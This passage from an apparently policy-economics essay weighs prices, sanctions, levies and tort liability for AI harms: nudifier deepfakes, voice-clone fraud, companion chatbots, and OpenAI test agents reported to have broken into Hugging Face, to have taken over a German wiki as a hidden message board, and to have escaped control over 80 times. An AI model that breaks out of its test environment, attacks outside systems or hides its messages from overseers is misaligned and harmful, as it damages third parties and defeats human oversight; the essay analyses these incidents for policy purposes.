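Prices and sanctions also affect behaviour differently. A price raises the cost of an activity gradually, so if the government sets a charge on electricity a fifth too low, companies will use somewhat too much. A sanction makes the cost jump as soon as someone breaks the rule, so most drivers will still keep clear of a fire station even if the fine for blocking it is a fifth too low. Living Economics, a teaching site that summarises Cooter's article, adds that most people obey a reasonable rule backed by a reasonable penalty,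 so the size of the penalty may matter less than choosing the right rule.

Cooter concluded that officials should use prices when they can measure the harm but do not know how much of the activity is best. They should use sanctions when they know what people ought to do but cannot measure the harm of falling short. Data centres fit the case for a price, since economists can estimate the damage from a ton of carbon but no official knows how much computing society should do. Sexual deepfakes fit the case for a sanction, since people should make none without consent and nobody can say with any confidence how much a fake image harms the classmate it depicts.

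### A fine that made parents later

A charge can even encourage the behaviour it is meant to discourage. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (1998) studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where some parents collected their children late and a teacher had to stay behind. For the first four weeks, the researchers only counted the late parents. Six centres then introduced a fine of 10 shekels per child, less than 1 per cent of the monthly fee, for parents more than ten minutes late. The other four did not. The six centres dropped the fine after twelve weeks, and the researchers kept counting for four more.

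At the centres with the fine, the number of late parents rose to about double and stayed there after the fine ended. There was no such rise at the other centres. Apparently parents had been coming on time partly out of consideration for the teachers. Once they could pay, they treated the extra time as a service, and they kept using it when it became free again.

Living Economics points to the design of the fine. It was the same however late the parent came, it was added to the monthly bill, and hardly anyone knew who had been late. When a French city later fined late parents, lateness fell instead. The city had explained how lateness affected the staff, set the fine according to the delay and the parents' income, and kept the power to exclude a child as a last resort. In Cooter's terms, the Haifa centres charged something close to a price, while the French city imposed a sanction.

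The result applies only partly to AI misuse. Some people who could easily use AI to undress a classmate in a photo refrain because they think it wrong, and a lawful charge of €5 might persuade them that it was a purchase like any other. But regular customers of these sites already lack that scruple. The experiment also tested only one small fine, which teachers could apply to every late parent they saw, so it does not show that a heavy penalty would backfire. The result is still a good reason not to put a small charge on conduct that conscience already restrains. Companies may react similarly, and Faivre and Cen warn that they may treat an AI tax as a fee and carry on as before.

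### Harms that payment does not excuse

Suppose a fake image does €10,000 of harm and a wealthy man would pay €20,000 to make it. Under a Pigouvian charge of €10,000 he would still make it, and the gains would exceed the losses by €10,000. Most people would object that his enjoyment should not count and that the woman in the picture did not consent.

*Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) provides terms for this objection. Under a liability rule, anyone may take something from you if they pay a value set by the state. Under a property rule, they need your agreement, at a price you choose. If something is inalienable, you cannot sell it even if you want to. A Pigouvian charge resembles a liability rule, except that the treasury gets the money rather than the victim. The EU ban gives adults something like a property rule, since an image is lawful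 if the person shown explicitly consents. The ban also makes sexual images of children inalienable.

Calabresi and Melamed also argued that the penalty for theft has to be higher than the value of the stolen goods, because if the law charged thieves only that value, anybody could turn a property rule into a liability rule at will.

If people have a right not to appear in fake nude images, they might equally have a right to clean air. Smoke from a power station enters people's lungs without their consent and kills some of them, yet economists are content to charge for it. The two cases seem to differ in whether the harm is part of the purpose. A power station would be just as useful if its smoke hurt nobody, whereas a nudifier's customers want to expose a real person. The European Parliament's *AI Act* quotes Michael McNamara, one of the members who steered the bill, as saying that the purpose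 is to humiliate. Banning nudifiers therefore takes away nothing that anyone has a good claim to keep. This makes the rights argument convincing for deliberate abuse of a particular person, but much less so for useful work that exposes many people to a small risk.

### Whether a large enough penalty works as well

Economists who follow Gary Becker's work on crime reply that people respond to the expected penalty, which is the amount multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. If the expected penalty exceeds anything an offender could gain, nobody who weighs penalties this way will offend, whether legislators call it a tax or a punishment. The amount does not have to match the victim's suffering, so nobody needs to measure that suffering.

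The reply's arithmetic is correct, but its argument is much weaker when few offenders are caught. A hypothetical site might make 750,000 prohibited images a year for users in the EU and earn €2 million in profit from them. That is about one image for every ten visits, given the average traffic of the sites Mantzarlis studied. The table shows what the maximum fixed fine of €35 million would mean for the site's owner.

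| Chance of the fine in a year | Expected fine | Expected fine per image | Exceeds the €2 million profit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | €35 million | €47 | Yes |
| 10% | €3.5 million | €4.67 | Yes |
| 5% | €1.75 million | €2.33 | No |
| 1% | €350,000 | €0.47 | No |

The fine can deter this owner if the chance of paying it is above about 6 per cent a year. But a site that earns €2 million probably does not have €35 million, and its owner may live abroad and reopen under another name. If the authorities could collect only €3 million, the yearly chance of paying would have to be above about 67 per cent to deter the owner.

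Individual users are even harder to deter with fines. If a student would pay €50 for the picture and has a one in a thousand chance of being caught, the fine would have to be more than €50,000, which few students could pay. Prison or expulsion would be a more serious threat, but it would be unfair to multiply one student's punishment by a thousand because others weren't caught.

A tax would need enforcement just as a ban would, because the tax authority would have to find the sites and count the images. A tax set as a share of the price would raise nothing on images that the sites give away. When Mantzarlis tried ten sites with a picture of an AI-generated person, six showed a nude result for free. None of the ten refused, but because the person was not real, the test did not show that any site had breached the ban.

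A ban also affects the companies around the offender, an advantage that Becker's arithmetic leaves out. Nudifier sites depend on mainstream firms such as Google and the internet company Cloudflare, and Mantzarlis found advertisements on Meta for the platform behind one such site. If nudifiers were lawful and taxed, these firms could treat them like any other customer. Because nudifiers are illegal, the Commission could ask Google, Apple and Meta on the first day what they were doing to keep them out. Shultz and colleagues want to go further, with duties on app stores, payment companies and website hosts, including liability for failing to prevent the abuse. These companies have assets in Europe and reputations to protect, so penalties are a more credible threat to them than to an anonymous owner offshore.

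### A charge on the misuse that remains

Banning nudifiers still leaves general image generators, which have many good uses but will sometimes produce a prohibited picture despite their safeguards. During the drafting of the law, AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) argued that providers who take appropriate precautions should not be liable for other people's misuse. This limit on liability is reasonable, but the person in the picture is hurt just as badly whether or not the provider took precautions.

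A charge could cover this remaining harm. Suppose a company's system makes a billion images a year, 5,000 of them prohibited, and the government charges the company €10,000 for each prohibited image, or €50 million in total. A better filter that costs €20 million a year and stops 3,000 of those images would cut the charge by €30 million, so the company has a reason to buy it even if regulators already consider its safeguards adequate. The company pays for running a useful system that some people misuse, but the images remain unlawful and anyone who makes them deliberately still faces sanctions.

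Counting the prohibited images would be difficult. If companies reported their own failures, those that searched hardest would pay the most. Auditors could instead try a standard set of forbidden requests on every system and multiply the failure rate by the estimated number of attempts. Testing with real faces raises legal problems, and Mantzarlis suggests a protected scheme that uses donated photos. None of these methods would cover someone who runs a downloaded model at home, because no company sees what that person makes.

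### Paying for help to victims

The ban does not set up a fund for victims. Victims keep their existing rights under national law, but a lawsuit is of little use against someone who is anonymous or has no money. They also need images removed quickly. Shultz and colleagues point out that American and British rules now require platforms to remove such images within 48 hours, while EU law sets no fixed deadline.

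A levy could fund legal help and counselling for victims, and staff to get images taken down. If these services cost €50 million a year and lawful providers together made 5 billion images a year, the levy would be 1 cent per image. Faivre and Cen mention a similar arrangement in the United States, where fees from tobacco companies help pay for tobacco regulation. The levy would not be a Pigouvian charge, because its rate would depend on the services' budget and a careful company would pay as much per image as a careless one.

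Taking the money from offenders first would be fairer. The American Crime Victims Fund, for example, gets most of its money from fines and penalties in federal criminal cases. But if fines on nudifiers are as hard to collect as the figures above suggest, they will not cover the cost of helping everyone the sites have harmed.

### Fraud, where the loss is money

Criminals also use AI to imitate voices and faces to steal money. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent fraudsters about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of senior colleagues. Repayment can undo much more of the harm from this kind of fraud than of the harm from a sexual deepfake. Someone who loses £5,000 and gets it back has still had a shock, but is otherwise about as well off as before.

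Since October 2024, banks and other payment firms in Britain have had to refund most individuals who are tricked into sending money by bank transfer within the country, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving firms each bear half the cost, so both have a reason to stop suspicious payments. They can refuse to refund customers who were grossly careless. If the scammer used an AI-cloned voice, the company whose AI cloned it pays nothing under these rules.

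Repaying the victim does not make fraud acceptable. If we count only the money, the thief gains what the victim loses, much as power companies gain what households pay when electricity prices rise. Yet nobody concludes that fraud is harmless, or that it should be legal for thieves who return the money when caught. Fraud also has costs that refunds to victims don't cover. Faivre and Cen include spending on insurance and better security, which falls partly on people who were never robbed.

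There is a reasonable case for making AI companies contribute to the refunds, but a fair charge would have to depend on how often each company's system is used for fraud, and a recording of a cloned voice may not show which system made it. Splitting the cost in proportion to revenue would make companies that check a speaker's consent pay for fraud committed with the systems of companies that don't. A lower rate for systems that put a traceable mark in their recordings would reduce that problem, though it would give criminals a reason to use systems that don't mark them.

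### Whether honest users should pay

Providers would probably pass some of any levy on to their customers, most of whom have harmed nobody. A parent who makes a birthday card with an image generator would pay 1 cent towards the fund for victims. The sum is trivial, but it is awkward in principle to charge the parent for other people's crimes, much as a tobacco tax charges self-controlled smokers to correct other people's mistakes.

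Supporters of a tax can answer that the price of a product should cover the harm that comes from selling it, including harm done by customers who misuse it. Shoppers already pay for shoplifting through higher prices. But a flat charge per image, like a token tax, would fall mainly on harmless users.

A charge on the misuse that gets past a company's filters is easier to defend, because honest users can partly avoid it. In the earlier example, the €50 million comes to 5 cents for each of the company's billion images. A rival of the same size that let through only 1,000 prohibited images would owe €10 million, or 1 cent per image. If both companies passed on the full charge, a customer who switched to the rival would save 4 cents per image and give business to the safer company. Customers can't do this if one company dominates the market or all companies have equally good filters. In those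 cases, it would be fairer to pay for victims' services out of general taxation, since honest users have no special duty to help the victims of a crime.

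## AI agents that break into outside computers: charging for a risk of harm

In July 2026 about 700 AI agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that runs a website for sharing AI models and data. (An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task with little human direction.) OpenAI was testing the agents, and nobody there meant them to attack an outside company. The harm was a by-product of work that OpenAI had other reasons to do, like a factory's pollution, whereas a student who uses a nudifier to make a fake nude picture intends the harm. But a factory pollutes every day, while most tests hurt nobody and one could conceivably do enormous damage, so any charge has to put a price on the risk.

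### The break-in and the lawsuit

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruders reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no sign of tampering with its public models. It had to rebuild the affected machines, replace its credentials and bring in outside specialists, and it advised users to replace their own access tokens as a precaution. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the agents also accessed five customers' datasets. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) called the known data loss fairly benign because the agents had taken the answers to a cybersecurity test, but warned that it could have been worse.

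Hugging Face was one of several victims. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* lists other incidents that OpenAI has admitted, in which OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki to use as a hidden message board, leaked images belonging to 53 ChatGPT users, and entered a private section of an Australian government health portal. Anthropic and Google have disclosed break-ins by their own models during testing. Most of these victims had no part in the tests and no chance to refuse. Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker* quotes the economist Alex Tabarrok, who calls the costs that a lab's test puts on third parties "a classic externality".

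California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was foreseeable because OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI misled people about its safeguards. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though by the state's account it had disclosed only 27 of those cases to the public. An OpenAI spokesman said that the lawsuit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

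The state relies on two laws, which protect different people. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, including misleading a company's own customers. The law of public nuisance protects rights that a whole community shares, so it can help people who have never dealt with OpenAI.

California wants court orders that would make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations. It also wants $2,500 from each of the two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its operating company, for every violation of the Unfair Competition Law. If a court counted each of 80 incidents once against each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, though it might count violations differently. In July, Hugging Face's chief executive asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to help his company's community build defences, according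 to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*, and OpenAI did not commit to this.

Neither sum measures the harm. According to the complaint, the public also should not have to "bear the cost" of protecting itself from unsafe experiments, and no victim's claim for damages would cover all of that cost. A hospital that spends more on security because agents might escape from a lab has lost money even if no agent ever reaches its computers. A charge on the risk could make the lab take that spending into account.

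### Which harms already lower the price

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) contains the most detailed economic model of such charges. In the model, a single developer can sell licences for an AI system to a fixed number of identical households. Internal harm falls on the household that buys the licence, for example when the system manipulates its user into a bad decision. External harm falls on a household because other people use the system, as when social media polarises voters who never use it. External harm to every household increases as more people use the system.

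Suppose a licence gives its buyer 10 of benefit and 3 of internal harm. A buyer who foresees the harm will pay no more than 7. The developer therefore loses 3 on each sale, as it would if the government charged it for the harm, and could raise its price by making the product safer. A buyer who overlooks the harm will pay 10. The developer then gains nothing from removing the harm, and the buyer has paid 10 for something worth 7.

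Harm to others doesn't lower the price in either case. A household might know exactly how much damage its licence does to everyone else and still pay the full 10, because refusing to buy would mostly benefit other people. In the model, the other households can't protect themselves by not buying, because their neighbours' licences harm them either way.

If each licence also causes 8 of external harm, the total harm is 11. This exceeds the product's value of 10, so society would be better off without it. If buyers foresee the 3 of internal harm, a charge of 8 is enough to stop the release, because the developer can get only 7 per licence. If buyers overlook that harm, the developer sells at 10, pays the 8 and keeps 2, while society loses 1 on every licence. The charge then has to be 11, the sum that the joint formula for sin taxes and Pigouvian charges would give.

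As with soda and cigarettes, harm to others always needs correcting, but harm to users needs correcting only when they overlook it. In the OpenAI case, a levy for the break-ins would not require evidence that ChatGPT's subscribers had misjudged what they were buying. A levy to protect users would need that evidence, and the best of it comes from companion chatbots.

Guerreiro and colleagues add that a developer has a small personal reason to care about external harm, because it lives in the same society and bears some of that harm itself. They assume that internal harm does not affect the developer, so if buyers overlook internal harm, nothing in the market limits it.

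### Paying after the harm or before it

Regulators could charge for external harm after it happens, when they know how large it is, or in advance, based on how much harm they expect. In the model, charging afterward works perfectly if developers and society expect the same harm and developers can pay.

Guerreiro and colleagues think developers are usually more optimistic than everyone else. Suppose a licence is worth 10 to its buyer and does the buyer no harm, and there are 100 households. Society expects each licence to do 0.2 of harm to each household, or 20 in total, so nobody should sell any. The developer expects only 0.05 of harm to each household. (Its own share of the harm is small enough to ignore.)

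Under a charge for actual damage, the developer expects to pay 5 per licence and keep the other 5, so it releases the product. By society's estimate, each licence makes people 10 worse off on balance. This can happen even if the developer is honest and accepts the bill in full, because it expects the bill to be small. A charge of 20 in advance stops the release, because no buyer will pay more than 10 and the developer's expectations no longer affect what it owes.

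The charge in advance is only as accurate as the forecast behind it. If the developer's figure of 0.05 was right, the government has blocked a product that would have brought 10 of benefit and 5 of harm, a net loss of 500 over 100 licences. A charge for actual damage would have let the product go ahead and collected the 5, which is an advantage when officials know less about a system than the company that built it. Guerreiro and colleagues avoid this difficulty by taking society's beliefs as the standard.

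They also show that a charge in advance can go wrong even when society's forecast is sound. A developer can learn about the risks by first releasing a system to a few people. A larger trial is more likely to reveal the truth but does more harm if the system is dangerous. Suppose society thinks the system is equally likely to be harmless or to do 0.4 of harm to each household per licence, an expected harm of 0.2. The optimistic developer puts the chance of the harmful version at one in eight, an expected harm of 0.05. The chance that a trial reveals whether the system is harmful is the square root of the share of households that take part, so a trial with 25 of the 100 households has a 50 per cent chance. If the system proves harmless, everyone can have it in the next period, which counts as much as the first.

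With these figures, the best trial has about 6 households. Each trial licence costs society a net 10, and the knowledge from each additional licence is worth that much only up to about the sixth. A developer that pays 20 in advance for each trial licence also loses 10 on it. But the developer is more confident that the trial will go well, so it expects to profit more from learning the result and chooses 19 households.

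| Number of households the developer would choose for the trial | Charge of 20 per licence | Charge of 27.50 per licence |
|---|---|---|
| Developer that shares society's view | 6 | 2 |
| Optimistic developer | 19 | 6 |

The higher charge corrects the optimistic developer's behavior but makes the cautious developer's trial too small to teach anyone much. The regulator would need to charge each developer according to that developer's beliefs, which the regulator can't observe. Asking developers what they believe wouldn't work, because optimists would pay more, so every developer would claim to be worried.

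Guerreiro and colleagues recommend a solution that does not depend on what the developer believes. The regulator limits the trial to 6 households, looks at the results, and then either approves the product for everyone or orders its withdrawal. Both kinds of developer will sell all 6 licences, since each licence brings in 10. Britain's financial regulator introduced such trials for new financial products in 2015, and more than 50 other regulators have copied it. A tax could do the same if it took all the revenue of any developer that chose the wrong trial size, but in Cooter's terms that would be a sanction rather than a price.

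This kind of trial would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. In the model, harm comes from customers using a product, so a trial with few customers does little harm. OpenAI's agents had no customers, and they broke into other people's computers during the test meant to measure how dangerous they were. To be useful here, the regulator would have to approve risky experiments inside the company before they began. It would limit the number of agents and check how well the test environment was isolated, instead of counting licences. That requires skilled inspectors. Guerreiro and colleagues also accept that large companies might bend the rules in their own favour and that the cost of complying could hold back innovation.

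### Damage that no company could pay for

Another flaw in charging for actual damage is that the bill could exceed what the developer can pay, which would be true even if developers were as worried as everybody else. Shareholders have limited liability, so they can lose what they put into a company but do not have to pay its remaining debts. *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* (Baker, 2026) quotes an illustration by the policy writer Dean Ball in which someone uses an Anthropic model for a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage. Ball put Anthropic's value at $800 billion, all of which would cover only 16 per cent of the damage.

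In the earlier example, suppose the developer now agrees with society about the average harm of 0.2, but the harm comes all at once. There is a 1 per cent chance that each licence does 20 of harm to each household, and a 99 per cent chance that it does none. If the developer sells 100 licences at 10 each, it takes in 1,000, and in the bad case the damage is 200,000. If 1,000 is all the developer has, its expected loss is 1 per cent of that, which is 10, or 0.1 per licence, whereas the full charge would have been 20 per licence. It will release the product even though it knows that the expected harm is twice the benefit.

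Guerreiro and colleagues assume that a charge can never exceed the developer's revenue in the same period. Under this cap, a charge in advance still stops a harmful release, because taking the whole price leaves the developer with no reason to sell. But it does not keep trials small enough, because each trial licence costs the developer almost nothing. Limiting the size of the trial directly still works, because the developer does not need money to comply.

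### Making small accidents pay for large ones

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, law professor Gabriel Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate the victims. A company that expects to pay only for ordinary accidents therefore has far too little reason to be careful. Weil proposes to deal with limited liability by using tort law, under which people sue those who have injured them, to charge companies more for the accidents they can pay for.

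Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026) summarises the framework in three parts. The first is strict liability, under which a victim would not have to prove that the company had been careless. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* compares this to the existing rule for people injured by a neighbour's dynamite or pet tiger. Second, companies would have to carry insurance, and more of it as their systems gained dangerous capabilities. Third, punitive damages, which a court adds to a victim's compensation, would cover the risks that no insurer could.

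Suppose a testing programme has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a break-in that does $10 million of damage, and a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe that does $10 trillion. The expected damage is $100,000 from the break-in and $100 million from the catastrophe. Better isolation would cost $30 million and halve both risks. A company that will only ever pay for break-ins would save an expected $50,000 by buying it, so it would not buy it. Under Weil's scheme, a court that dealt with a break-in would add $10 billion in punitive damages. The expected punitive damages would be $100 million, the same as the expected damage from the catastrophe, so spending $30 million on isolation would save the company an expected $50 million or so.

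A victim that had lost $10 million would receive about $10 billion, which seems hard to justify as compensation. The punitive part could go to the treasury instead, which would make the scheme much like a Pigouvian charge due only after an accident. The scheme would also require a change in the law, because American courts greatly limit punitive damages, as Weil acknowledges in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, his summary of the proposal.

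A court would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. In the example, lowering the estimate from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million would cut the award from $10 billion to $1 billion. Experts might well disagree by more than a factor of ten, so companies would find it hard to predict what they would owe.

Companies might also prevent the small accidents without making the large ones any less likely. If OpenAI had blocked its agents from Hugging Face's website, it would have avoided this lawsuit but not the underlying danger. Weil accepts that his scheme could give companies a strong incentive to eliminate these "warning shots". He would therefore allow punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways of preventing the small accident would also have reduced the risk of catastrophe. That is sensible, but a court would have to work out which precautions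 the company should have taken and what else they would have prevented. Weil also concedes that the scheme works poorly for kinds of catastrophe that smaller accidents are unlikely to precede. The many escapes during testing suggest that smaller accidents may precede a catastrophic loss of control over agents.

Guerreiro and colleagues' point about optimism applies here too. If the company in the example believed that the chance of a break-in was 1 in 1,000, it would expect to pay about $10 million and would not spend $30 million to halve the risk. Compulsory insurance could help, because the company would pay a premium in advance based on the insurer's forecast instead of its own. The premium would act like a regulator's advance charge, but a private firm would calculate it.

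Insurers may not be ready for that role. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and finds that insurers cover some losses, explicitly exclude others and leave the rest unclear. Insurance Business' *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage* explains that standard cyber policies assume a human decision or a failure by an identifiable firm. It reports that no existing policy specifies whether the developer or the company using an agent is liable when the agent goes beyond its instructions.

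Large damages may also make companies less willing to look for danger. Ramakrishnan, in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, argues that the threat of lawsuits discourages AI developers from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks, though society relies heavily on them to do this, and he favours regulation in advance. California complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mainly with public material and redacted messages, which is at least consistent with his worry. Strict liability would ease part of the problem, because a company that must pay for damage whether or not it knew of the danger gains less from not knowing. But a court could still use the company's own research to help justify larger punitive damages.

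Damages, like fines on nudifier sites, also deter less when the culprit may never be identified. When Hugging Face published its first statement, on 16 July, it did not know whose model had attacked it. OpenAI admitted responsibility five days later. Larger damages would make such an admission more expensive.

Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability directly addresses the main problem, which is that developers create risks they do not bear. He rejects the view that lawsuits should only fill gaps until regulators take over. *Liability for AI Harms*, a Cognitive Revolution interview with Weil, describes him as more concerned with third parties than with how AI companies treat their own customers. Guerreiro and colleagues' model supports that priority where customers understand the risks, because the price they are willing to pay already gives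 the company a reason to protect them.

Liability seems most useful for accidents that are frequent enough for companies to expect and small enough for them to pay for, such as break-ins whose damage takes the victim a few weeks to repair. For dangers that developers dismiss or could never pay for, requiring approval before a test is the better safeguard. A government could use both, letting victims sue even over a test it had approved.

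### Taxing each AI system on its record

Avi-Yonah (2025), in *Can Tax Policy Help Us Control Artificial Intelligence?*, suggests using the income tax instead. Governments would construct indices of the harm that AI systems do, such as how often a system invents facts about people or how much copyrighted material was used to build it, and each system's tax rate would depend on its scores. Investors already use similar ratings of companies' environmental and social records.

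Avi-Yonah has in mind systems that learn from experience and that their programmers cannot fully control. Because a company like Google does many other things, he would tax the AI system separately from its owner. The law would make the owner fully liable for everything the system did unless the owner put it in a separate corporation. He is sure that every AI company would do so immediately, as companies once did with asbestos.

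He prefers this to the EU's AI Act because officials can revise an index as the technology changes, while a law that sorts systems into fixed levels of risk may soon be out of date. He also thinks a tax would be quicker than lawsuits, because it can be charged without waiting for a court case. Google's dispute over digitising library books took ten years, and people who suffer small harms can rarely afford to sue.

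The separate corporation is the weakest part of the plan for victims of a break-in, because they could claim only what the AI system's own corporation had. The plan would deliberately recreate the limited liability that Weil is trying to overcome. The government could reduce this problem by requiring each corporation to hold enough capital or insurance, but the insurance would then serve much of the purpose that Avi-Yonah intends for the tax.

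An income tax is also a poor measure of harm to others. Suppose two AI systems have the same record of break-ins, which adds 5 percentage points to their tax rates. One earns $1 billion a year and pays an extra $50 million, while the other earns $10 million and pays an extra $500,000. A system still in testing earns nothing, so the agents that attacked Hugging Face would have owed no tax. A fixed charge per incident would fit the harm better, but it would have to rely partly on companies' own reports. By California's account, OpenAI published only about a third of its incidents.

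Avi-Yonah holds that the ideal regulatory tax raises no revenue, because it ends the behaviour it targets. His principle is closer to a prohibition than to Pigou's tax. Ending the behaviour is a reasonable aim for break-ins, which nobody wants, but it would be the wrong aim for a charge on risky testing, because some of that testing is worth its risk and should continue after the company has paid.

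Since companies can easily move servers and programs, he would let each country tax an AI system according to how many users the system has there. He adds that users are "the people whom we want primarily to protect". That may be true of a system that gives false medical advice, but the German wiki and the Australian health portal were not users of OpenAI's agents. A country where few people use the company's products could suffer many break-ins and collect very little from the tax.

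## Companion chatbots: taxing the user's own attachment

A companion chatbot is an AI system that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. While OpenAI's agents harmed outsiders when they broke into Hugging Face, most of the harm a companion chatbot might do falls on the person who chose to talk to it. A levy on these chatbots would therefore have to be mainly a sin tax, and its rate would depend on the internality, the part of the harm that users overlook.

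Such a tax could affect many people. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, surveyed 2,028 British adults and found that a third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4 per cent did so every day. Most of that third used general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, so a tax on apps sold as companions would miss much of the use it was meant to cover.

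### What happens to people who talk to a chatbot every day

The best-known trial comes from MIT and OpenAI. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to a free choice of topic, a daily personal prompt or a daily impersonal prompt. By the end, participants were slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less, but the coefficient for each change was only −0.02. The trial had no comparison group without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes.

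More worryingly, people who talked for longer each day ended the month lonelier (a coefficient of 0.03), saw less of other people (−0.05) and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot (0.10), after adjusting for where they started. But the researchers did not assign how long anyone talked, so people having a bad month may have talked more. Emotional dependence was also low on average, at 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after a week of use.

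Other trials have found short-term relief. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, had people talk to a friendly chatbot for 15 minutes a day for a week. Their average loneliness score fell from 36.6 before a session to 30.7 after it. In the team's earlier experiment, talking to a chatbot once helped about as much as talking to a stranger, while watching YouTube made no significant difference. The relief does not seem to build up, though, because loneliness also fell over the week in a comparison group that only filled in a daily survey. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a trial of a wellbeing app at several universities, found gains in students' positive mood and sense of belonging.

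UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial with 296 first-term university students. Every day for two weeks, they texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive chatbot, or wrote one sentence in a journal. Only those who texted a person became less lonely. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports a drop of about 9 per cent. The chatbot eased bad moods more than the journal did, but it didn't reduce loneliness any more than the journal.

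Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, compared ten minutes a day on Replika, a companion app, with ten minutes of word games such as Wordle. After three weeks, the 155 people who finished showed no significant difference between groups in loneliness or social health. In a follow-up survey four weeks later, 62 per cent of the word-game players said they had carried on after the trial, compared with 22 per cent of the Replika users. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) observes that this difference complicates the idea that companions are inherently addictive. The result is weaker evidence about people who seek out a companion, because the researchers decided who got one.

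In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead took AI away from 625 regular ChatGPT users. They blocked more than thirty AI assistants in the users' browsers and paid them to stay away for either two weeks or one day. Loneliness fell by 0.1 standard deviations more in the two-week group, a small effect. Two weeks after the trial, the difference was 0.16 standard deviations. The two-week group also met more people in person, and their working hours did not change significantly. Their mood and general wellbeing were no better than those of the one-day group.

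Most participants in that trial used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and only 3 per cent of the conversations collected dealt with relationships or personal reflection. Some said that without AI they had asked relatives or colleagues for help. If AI makes people lonelier by replacing these requests for help, a tax on companion chatbots would target the wrong product.

None of these trials provides much evidence about people who are deeply attached to a companion. About 70 per cent of Fang and colleagues' participants had never used one. Zhao and colleagues accepted only people who would give up AI for $40 a week, and someone in love with a chatbot might well refuse. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed users of the companion service Character.AI at least twice and found that sustained companionship predicted lower wellbeing, apparently because users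 had less contact with other people. But this was not an experiment, and unhappy people may have kept their companions for longer. A large harm to a small group could still justify some tax, but most of the current evidence for such harm is of this weaker, observational kind.

### Harm, and harm that users overlook

Suppose a widower spends his evenings talking to a chatbot and sees less of his friends. If he knows this and still prefers the chatbot, he may be harming himself, but there is no internality to correct. There is one if he hasn't noticed that his friends have stopped calling, or if he plans each morning to go out but always stays in. His loneliness score would be the same in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

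Kirk and colleagues came closest to observing the second kind of case. They modified an open AI model so they could adjust its manner gradually from cold and formal to chatty and eager to bond. More than 2,000 adults then talked to one version each, for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. At the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 percentage points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap was only 4 points. Yet over the month people felt 6 points sadder when conversations with the warm versions ended, and afterwards they were more inclined to seek out AI companionship again. The conversations did not improve their emotional or social health.

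Psychologists describe this as wanting something more while liking it less. It resembles the gap Kahneman and colleagues identified between what people choose and what they enjoy. Kirk and colleagues found the pattern in 23 per cent of participants, while 45 per cent came to both want and like the chatbot more. They estimate that for every 23 people who use a warm version instead of a cold one, one more will show the pattern. When the conversations are also about emotional matters, the estimate is one more for every 11.

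This evidence suggests an internality but doesn't establish one. The researchers fixed how long people talked, so nobody could overuse the chatbot. They measured wanting mainly by how sad people felt when a conversation ended, and this sadness rose most in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. People can be sad to lose something they never overused. At the end, participants still found the warm versions a little more engaging.

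Some mistakes can instead lead people to use companion chatbots too little. De Freitas and colleagues asked people to predict how they would feel after 15 minutes with a chatbot, on a scale where higher numbers meant lonelier and less connected. The average prediction was 43.6, and the average afterwards was 34.5. For someone who avoids companions because they expect to feel lonelier than they would, the joint formula for corrective taxes would give a subsidy.

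Zhao and colleagues' result looks more like a harm that users overlook. A man who asks ChatGPT for a recipe probably doesn't think about the phone call to his sister he would otherwise have made. After their two weeks without AI, participants also said they used it less than the comparison group did, as we would expect if they had learned something about this harm. But the usage records some of them shared showed no significant difference, and the researchers hadn't asked them at the start what they expected to happen.

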